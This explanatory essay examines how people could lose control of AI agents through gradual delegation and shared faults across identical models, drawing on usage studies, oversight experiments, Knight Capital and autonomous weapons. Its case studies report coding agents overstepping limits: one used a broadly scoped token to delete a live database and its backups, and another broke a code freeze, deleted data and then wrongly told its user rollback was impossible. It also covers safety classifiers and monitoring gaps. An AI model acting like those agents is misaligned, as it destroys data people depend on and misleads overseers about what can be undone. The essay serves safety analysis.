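# Unplanned automation and shared faults: how people could lose control of AI systems by accident

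## What losing control means, and how failures can be linked

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an automated system does. Most writing on the subject concerns a very capable AI that works against its overseers, but people could also lose control without a hostile AI, for two reasons. First, people hand over tasks gradually, often without ever choosing to give a machine the final decision, so machines come to take consequential actions that nobody directed. Second, many of those machines run the same code, so one fault can make a large number of them fail at once.

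Unplanned automation and shared faults are each usually survivable alone. If a firm has drifted into letting a program approve its payments and the program breaks, the firm will be disrupted for a while, but other firms will go on paying their bills, and it can borrow someone who still knows the job. If ten thousand identical programs share a fault but only make suggestions, the harm is limited because many of the clerks who see the odd suggestion will ignore it. When the two occur together, most of these protections disappear. The faulty programs act at the same moment with no clerk to check them, and the obvious substitute, another machine that does the same job, has the same fault. People who can do the work by hand are then needed everywhere at once, including in places where nobody recorded that a machine was in charge.

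In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that a faulty autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that if other weapons of its type shared the fault, large numbers of them could fail at once. A milder failure of this kind occurred in civilian computing in July 2024, when a faulty update to one CrowdStrike security product crashed millions of Windows machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had written about a "correlated automation failure" among AI systems in 2019.

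### Models, copies and agents

Developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on the examples and tasks its developers give it. To serve many customers, a company loads the same weights onto many computers. These copies can give different answers, because users give them different instructions and most models choose their words partly at random, but their underlying tendencies are the same. If training left the model with a blind spot for some kind of input, every copy has it. By contrast, two clerks who took the same course still have different habits and make mistakes at different times.

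An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. An agent's mistake can do immediate damage, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". By that definition, a firm that adopts an agent gives up some supervision before it has even discussed how to supervise it. The report describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025, alongside a rise in their autonomy, and says that in early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

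### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails would technically qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term much more strictly, as cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophes. The safety lab Apollo Research sorts events into three categories: deviations, which cause harm but have no national consequences; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

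The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines loss of control in a way that fits accidents better than most definitions do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted results. It also sets out a warning scale with five levels above a baseline, based on evidence of seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of goals that the designers did not intend.

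| Level | Label | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or live use |
| 1 | Low | Signs in research settings or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in live use, or several studies that converge on the same sign |
| 3 | High | Several live incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread live incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
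| 5 | Emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale to people, the economy and national security |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the world's current level, and they warn that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. The scale has a more basic weakness for accidents, because most of the seven signs are things a scheming machine would do. An ordinary defect in widely used software need not produce any of them, so the reading could stay at zero until the defect took effect and then jump to something that looks like Level 5.

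*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies two safety engineering tools to systems that contain AI: STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model from safety-critical industries, and STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with it. In the paper's basic picture, a human controller watches a process through sensors and acts on it through some mechanism, such as a settings change or an off switch, guided by a mental model of how the process behaves. The controller has lost control if the system operates outside its safety constraints, the bounds within which it must stay. This can happen even if no component breaks. The controller may omit a necessary action, take an unnecessary one, act at the wrong time, or keep acting for too long or too short a time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing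 and duration to be especially hard to get right when the AI runs much faster than the person.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions even in simple cases. Suppose a shop's pricing agent must stay within ten per cent of the list price, and one night it sells televisions for a pound each until an employee switches it off twenty minutes later. By the STAMP standard the shop lost control, because the system left its bounds. By the IST standard it mostly kept control, because the employee could still constrain the agent and did, though some of the sales could not be reversed. Now suppose the agent has priced everything correctly for two years, but the only employee who knew how to switch it off has left. Neither definition counts this as a loss of control, since nothing has gone out of bounds, though it can be described in STAMP's terms. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the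 engineer Nancy Leveson, point out that controls often decay well before any failure, as organisations grow complacent from a lack of accidents or as operators' understanding of the process goes out of date. Eventually some event exposes several of these weaknesses together, and investigators then tend to address that event without fixing the decay.

The IST wording is the better test of whether people have lost control, while STAMP better explains how they lose it. But the STAMP account is incomplete, because Barrett and colleagues analyse a single human controller over a single process. They leave out interactions between AI agents and between separate systems, where shared faults cause most of their damage.

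Losses of control also differ in their speed and in the part the AI plays, two distinctions that writers sometimes confuse. People may lose control in a sudden, overt takeover, or gradually, as weaknesses accumulate until something triggers them. The loss is *active* when the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and *passive* when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system bypasses its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually give up their agency.

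The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers active loss of control and gives the passive kind little more than a footnote. Its scenarios require people to deploy an AI that is able and inclined to undermine human control, in a setting where it has the opportunity. An accident requires only the deployment. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, but much of that disagreement is about what future systems will be able and inclined to do. Someone who finds scheming machines implausible therefore has no particular reason to dismiss the accidental route, although both routes depend partly on how widely firms deploy AI.

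People can lose control without a machine ending up in charge. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and observe that people can lose this through disruption alone. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its work, even though no AI has gained any. Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree, which depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level.

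Accidental loss of control does not fit neatly into either distinction. People slowly and passively hand over tasks to AI systems, and then a sudden failure occurs without any system acting to cause it.

### People in, on and out of the loop

How much harm a fault does depends a good deal on where people are when it happens. Engineers distinguish three arrangements, which a household thermostat can illustrate. If the thermostat has to wait for someone to press a button before it lights the boiler, that person is *in the loop*. An ordinary thermostat lights the boiler by itself, but while the owner is at home, able to feel the heat and reach the dial, the owner is *on the loop*, watching and able to intervene. In the case Scharre uses, the owner goes on holiday and the thermostat keeps running. The owner is then *out of the loop* and will find out how it performed only after coming home.

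Scharre (2015) argues in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that a machine's relationship to its human controller is separate from its complexity and from the task it performs. A simple thermostat runs unsupervised once its owner leaves the house, even though the device hasn't changed, while a sophisticated machine can stop for permission at every step. People can therefore leave the loop without anyone altering the machine or noticing that there was a decision to make.

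Scharre relates the three arrangements to what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is where it is performed and how long the failure lasts. When a person is in the loop, the machine halts by itself after each step, so a failure has little time to continue. When a person is on the loop, correction takes some time because signals must arrive and people must realize that something is wrong. When nobody can intervene, the failure may last until the task ends.

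His concept describes one system. A rough extension to a fleet, meaning all the machines that run the same program or the same trained model, is

D ≈ n × h × t

where h is the harm that one failing machine does per hour, t is the number of hours before someone corrects it, and n is the number of machines that fail together. Unplanned automation raises t and shared code raises n. If anything the formula is too kind, because t tends to grow with n: a technician who can reset one machine in an hour cannot reset a thousand of them in an hour.

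### Independent, common-cause and cascading failure

How failures are linked determines n. For example, ten houses in a terrace might each have a heater controlled by a thermostat that has a one in a hundred chance of failing on any winter night and leaving the house cold.

If the thermostats are of ten different makes and fail for unrelated reasons, such as a flat battery or a loose wire, the failures are *independent*. At least one house on the street goes cold on roughly one night in ten, and two or more go cold on about one night in 230. The chance that all ten fail on the same night is one in a hundred billion billion. In practice this never happens, so a family with no heating can always stay with a neighbour.

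Now suppose every house has the same thermostat, with software that misreads any outdoor temperature below minus 15 degrees, and that it gets this cold one night in a hundred. This is a latent fault, one that is present all along but has no effect until something triggers it. Each thermostat still fails one night in a hundred, and the average number of cold houses per night is unchanged. But the failures now have a *common cause*, so all ten houses lose their heating together, on one of the coldest nights of the year, with no warm house next door. Anyone who tested the thermostats one at a time would find them no worse than before, and the street would even seem safer if they counted the nights with complaints, because there would be about a tenth as many.

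In a *cascading* failure, one failure causes the next. Even if the ten houses all have different makes of thermostat, one house going cold could make the heater next door work harder against the cold wall, overheat and cut out, and the same could then happen in the house after that. If each failure spreads to the next house half the time, a failure at one end of the terrace will pass through all nine walls to the other end about once in 512 tries. A cascade takes time and needs a path, so somebody who sees it coming can stop it by insulating a wall. Insulation doesn't help with the software fault, because that fault is already in every house, while mixing makes of thermostat would help greatly with the software fault but does nothing about the cold walls.

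Common-cause and cascading failures are both correlated failures, meaning that the individual failures occur together more often than independent ones would. In practice, the two kinds mix. If only every second house has the faulty thermostat, a hard frost disables five heaters at once, and four of the other five houses then have a cold wall on both sides.

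## How tasks become automated without anyone deciding it

A firm may end up letting a program pay its suppliers without ever discussing whether it should. Suppose a wholesaler employs a clerk who checks each invoice against the delivery note before paying it. The owner buys an AI agent that reads the invoices and proposes payments, and the clerk approves them one by one. The proposals are nearly always right, so within a few months she spends a couple of seconds on each, and in a busy week she ticks a box that lets payments go through without her approval. Later the software company makes an automated check the default instead of the approval screen. The agent starts handing foreign invoices to another agent, which uses the same bank login. When the clerk retires, the owner doesn't replace her.

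People made decisions all the way through this story, but each decision was about something smaller than what came of it.

| Step | What somebody decided | What nobody decided |
|---|---|---|
| An agent suggests and a person approves | The owner bought a tool to save time | How closely the clerk should read each suggestion |
| Approval becomes routine | Nothing | That payments should go out unread |
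| A user switches approval off | The clerk got rid of a tedious prompt | Who would now notice a bad payment |
| The default changes | The software company picked a setting for all its customers | Whether the setting suited this firm's payments |
| The agent passes work to other agents | The owner gave one agent a bank login | Which other programs should have the login |
| Nobody does the task by hand | The owner saved a salary | That the firm should be unable to pay its bills without the agent |

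Programmers started using agents earlier than most other workers, so the best evidence on these steps comes from software development. Much of it comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code.

### Approval becomes routine

Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to show the user each command, such as one that installs a package or deletes a folder, and wait for approval before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

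In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after fifty or more prompts.

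The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them. Psychologists have studied a related tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, called automation bias, but tedium may explain much of the decline here.

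Nobody changes a setting at this step. A session log would record a human approving every action, and if a manager asked whether the firm still had a person in the loop, staff could truthfully say yes.

### Users switch approval off

Many users then stop approving at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how this happens. The researchers used two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 "tool calls" (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. This source covers thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't join the calls into sessions. The second was Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. To protect privacy, a Claude model classified the conversations and nobody read them.

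New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign of growing trust, though it adds that some users may have been adjusting a cautious default to suit their preferences. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to delegate from the beginning. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day.

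By the summer, the habit had spread well beyond them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some kinds of shell command in advance. Most of these rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, approves almost everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Users wanted to stop the interruptions, and probably few of them meant to approve so much.

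Anthropic also measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the earlier growth may also partly reflect who was using the product.

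The most reassuring finding is that more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have changed how they do it, letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting. On this reading, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The Decoder, a technology news site, put less weight on the change because experienced users intervene only slightly more often.

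In about a third of the interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. The interruptions therefore show that experienced users are at their desks and paying some attention, but give little evidence of whether they would catch a harmful command before it finished running.

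Among the tool calls from other companies' software, 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent), probably because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes mistakenly labelled calls as involving a human.

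Usage data from one company are incomplete. Agents built on other companies' models may have more freedom or less. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, and it is easy to supervise because people can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic often can't tell a real financial trade from a simulated one, and it can't see whether a customer's employee checks the result before it goes out. Anthropic has since let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR analyse about 250,000 conversations. This makes the analysis more independent, but the data still come from Anthropic. Usage logs also don't record whether a firm knows that its staff have stopped approving the agent's actions, or whether anyone there could still do the work without the agent.

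### The default changes

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that, from the following week, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in "auto mode" by default. In late October it extended this default to most Claude apps on those plans. Large business customers had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default too, after notifying their administrators. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks any that looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again.

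Users can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and a default that a user or administrator has pinned stays in place. Auto mode is stricter for someone who had been bypassing permissions. But someone who had never touched the settings went from approving the AI's actions to, at best, monitoring them and being able to step in, because of a decision another company made.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the check does the job better than people do, and the tester experiment strongly supports this. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. It also doesn't tire as a session goes on. Keeping a person behind the check would hardly have helped, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5 per cent.

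Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, a model graded them, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Inside Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of graphics processors.

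The check still missed 7 per cent of deliberately malicious actions in tests by Apollo Research, down from 12 per cent before Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2 per cent of what the old one had caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

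The drawback of the change is that one check now replaces many separate reviewers. Suppose agents at a hundred firms all attempt the same dangerous command in the same week, perhaps because a popular web page recommends it. If a person at each firm reviews it and catches 13.6 per cent of such commands, about 86 firms suffer the damage. The chance that all hundred reviewers miss it is about one in two million, so somebody will almost certainly notice and can warn the others. If the firms instead rely on a shared check that catches 89 per cent of such commands and gives the same result everywhere, the average number of firms damaged falls to 11, but about one command in nine gets through at all hundred firms and none of them raises the alarm.

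The example overstates the contrast. The check's verdict depends on context, such as whether a code repository is public, so it can differ between firms. People's mistakes aren't independent either, and tired reviewers who each catch such a command only 5 per cent of the time would all miss it about once in 170 tries. Auto mode is still probably the safer choice for almost any single user. But each user or administrator compares the check with their own reviewing. Garner Health, for instance, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees and had no reason to ask how many other companies would rely on the same check.

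### Longer tasks and passed-on permissions

Once the approval screen has gone, the person's main role is to give the initial instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. This division of labour is usually sensible, but execution decisions can include whether to run a command that wipes a disk.

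The amount of work an AI agent can do from one instruction is growing fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the stricter 80 per cent horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that public models' skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A supervisor who wants to approve each step of a four-hour job has to follow all of it, and one who waits for the result has to check half a working day's work at once.

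Agents do less well on everyday work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones. Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark results affect how much work people are tempted to hand over, while the company figures suggest how often that work will go wrong and somebody will need to notice.

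Firms could also delegate far more without any new model. In its February study, Anthropic compared its longest turns, which lasted around 45 minutes, with METR's 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, then a current model. The two numbers measure different things (human working time for METR, elapsed time for Anthropic), but Anthropic judged that agents could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

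An agent with a long task may start other agents and give them parts of it. In 2025 even the more sophisticated agents mostly ran as a single conversation, but by early 2026 some systems consisted of several agents that worked for hours. Permissions can spread along with the work. A computer system usually grants access to whoever presents a valid password or token (a long string of characters that works like a key), whatever its owner meant it to be used for. If the wholesaler gives an agent a bank login so that it can read statements, and the login also allows payments, then the agent can make payments too. If the agent passes the login to two helpers, three programs can empty the account, even though the owner only decided to let one program read statements.

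### Two deleted databases

Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's system, when it hit a problem with its credentials. To fix this, it used a token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that gave broad control over the company's storage at the cloud provider Railway. With a single command, the agent deleted a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups.

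The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that rental firms lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars. Accounts of the agent's task differ. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes routine infrastructure work in which the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. But it also quotes the agent's reply when staff asked about the deletion, which included "you never asked me to delete anything". The model generated that reply after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though on this point it matches Crane's account.

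At first the most recent usable backup seemed to be months old. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Railway could do this because it keeps separate "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failures, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway also changed its system to delay deletions of this kind.

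Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may make changes. But the instruction was only text in a conversation, and the agent could still alter the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate it from the copy used for development.

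The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin believed this at first but later posted that "the rollback did work", in a message that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

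Each of these failures affected one company and its customers, and both companies got their data back. They became famous because the founders posted about them, so they don't show how often agents do such things. PocketOS and Lemkin both relied on written instructions to limit what an agent would do, while the systems around it would have allowed almost anything. At PocketOS, a person watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. Lemkin had plenty of time, but his information about what he could still undo came from the program that had caused the damage.

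### When nobody does the task by hand

The last step is the hardest to document because it is the absence of people who know how to do the task. After a business automates a task, it stops hiring for it, and the remaining staff forget the details or move to other jobs. Some writers fear the same process could happen across whole economies, but a single firm can lose this knowledge within a few years just by not filling a vacancy.

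With agents, a firm can also come to depend immediately on work that its staff never had the skills to do. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people in software occupations achieved a verified success in 34 per cent of the sessions that produced code, and people in other occupations in 29 per cent. An accountant can therefore get a working program nearly as often as a programmer can, and the accountant's firm may come to depend on a program that nobody there could have written. Novices may also struggle more when such work goes wrong. Among sessions in the same study that ran into trouble, users whom a classifier rated as novices at the task gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, against 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

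After the PocketOS deletion, the disruption lasted for hours and people had to reconstruct records by hand. They could do so because they still knew what a reservation should contain and whom to ask.

### How much of this people choose

A sceptic can fairly reply that most delegation is deliberate and that people can take it back. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy need not follow from its capability and can be a deliberate design decision. The usage figures partly support this. The longest turns did not jump with each new model, as they would have if autonomy followed capability alone. Users also reject plans they dislike, and very few of agents' actions are irreversible.

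This describes some of the steps well. The owner chooses to buy an agent and the clerk chooses to switch off the prompts, and either can quickly reverse the decision. Someone also chooses a new default, and a customer can reverse it if someone there notices the change and knows what the old setting was for. But nobody chooses to stop reading the prompts, and no setting can make them start again. The description fits permissions even less well, because a firm can't withdraw access that it doesn't know it has given. And the rental firms that lost their bookings had no say in which agent PocketOS used or what that agent could access.

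Changes described as "reversible" also differ in how hard they are to undo. A setting takes seconds to restore, but an action can be undone only if somebody kept a copy. PocketOS recovered because Railway kept backups in case of hardware failure. The 0.8 per cent of tool calls that looked irreversible amount to about 8,000 in Anthropic's sample alone. Lost skill takes longest to recover. The wholesaler can switch off its payment agent at any time, but it then has to find someone who can match invoices to deliveries, and payments to suppliers will fall due before that person has learned the job.

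## Why people on hand may be unable to stop a failing system

To stop a failing machine, a supervisor has to notice the failure, work out what is happening, decide what to do and act. The machine usually keeps running in the meantime. According to Scharre, the damage it could do depends on how hazardous the task is, how long the failure lasts, how many mistakes the machine is fast enough to make in a minute, and how many wrong targets it can reach.

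The total harm from a failing fleet is roughly the harm per machine per minute, multiplied by the minutes until someone stops it and the number of machines affected. This formula simplifies by treating harm as steady, whereas a weapon runs out of ammunition and an agent that deletes a database does all its damage with one command. But it separates the minutes, which a supervisor can hope to reduce during a failure, from the other two terms, which designers and managers have mostly settled beforehand.

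### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Two are real. The HARM is a fast homing missile, and the Harpy is a flying munition that circles an area until it finds a radar, then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base. He supposes that all four use the same seeker, the part that recognises a radar, and that the seeker starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

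| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To fire at one known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | To send it to search an area | Over 2.5 hours | One for every Harpy already launched |
| Semi-autonomous drone | To approve each target the drone finds | Long patrols, but each missile flies only briefly | One |
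| Fully autonomous drone | To send it on patrol | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

A HARM and a Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy can search a far larger area for far longer, so it has more chances to find a wrong one. Its operators may be unable to call it back. When they launch it, they can only judge the area as a whole, whereas someone firing a HARM can consider whether the particular radar they are targeting stands among houses.

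The two drones make the more useful comparison, because they could search equally large areas with the same faulty seeker. The semi-autonomous drone's only safeguard against the fault is a person who looks at each target and can refuse it. Scharre notes that this assumes the operator has enough information to make a real decision and isn't approving targets as a formality. If operators approved targets as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the semi-autonomous drone could hit several wrong targets before anyone refused one. Scharre is similarly sceptical about relying on a driver to grab the wheel of an autonomous car at motorway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "the illusion of control".

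### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August that year it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff were at their desks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

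Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on, which didn't happen for seven years.

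In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. They meant to delete Power Peg and reused its "on" switch for the new feature. A technician copied the new code to the servers over several days but missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

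Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the account holding them collected leftovers from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

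By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges, in the agency's first enforcement of its rule on brokers' access to the markets.

The loss works out at about $10 million a minute. Dividing it among the servers takes some guesswork, because the SEC didn't record when the technicians removed the new code. Suppose they did it 25 minutes in. Then the faulty function ran on one server for 25 minutes and on eight servers for 20, which makes 185 server-minutes:

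$2.5 million per server-minute × 185 server-minutes ≈ $460 million

On this guess, Knight would have lost about $112 million if its staff had left the servers alone for the full 45 minutes, and the attempted repair quadrupled the loss. The real losses can't have been spread so evenly, and they depended partly on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Still, by trying to end the failure sooner, the staff spread it to more machines.

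### Noticing

Knight's employees missed emails that gave them nearly an hour and a half of warning. Three decades earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people miss such things. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Major General Michael Vane of the US Army, quoted in Breaking Defense, described the job of a Patriot missile crew as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Designers add an alarm to make up for lapses in attention, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good control system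 can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

People may also miss an AI agent's mistakes because faulty work often looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that passed the automatic checks in others, and had a defect that failed them in the rest. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

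Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 16 of the 31 completed task attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the basket held only two. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

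Differences like these are very uncertain with only 12 people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or offers concepts without data. Programmers working on their own product over several weeks might do better than participants in a laboratory, or they might get bored and do worse. The results still agree with the older research, and people easily caught visible failures, which supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

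The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished work doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. This is probably right about review, but watching an agent that is nearly always right is the kind of task people can keep up for only about half an hour.

### Understanding and deciding

Someone who notices a failure still has to understand it. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a plant, to get a feel for what it was doing. A person who takes over from a failed machine doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

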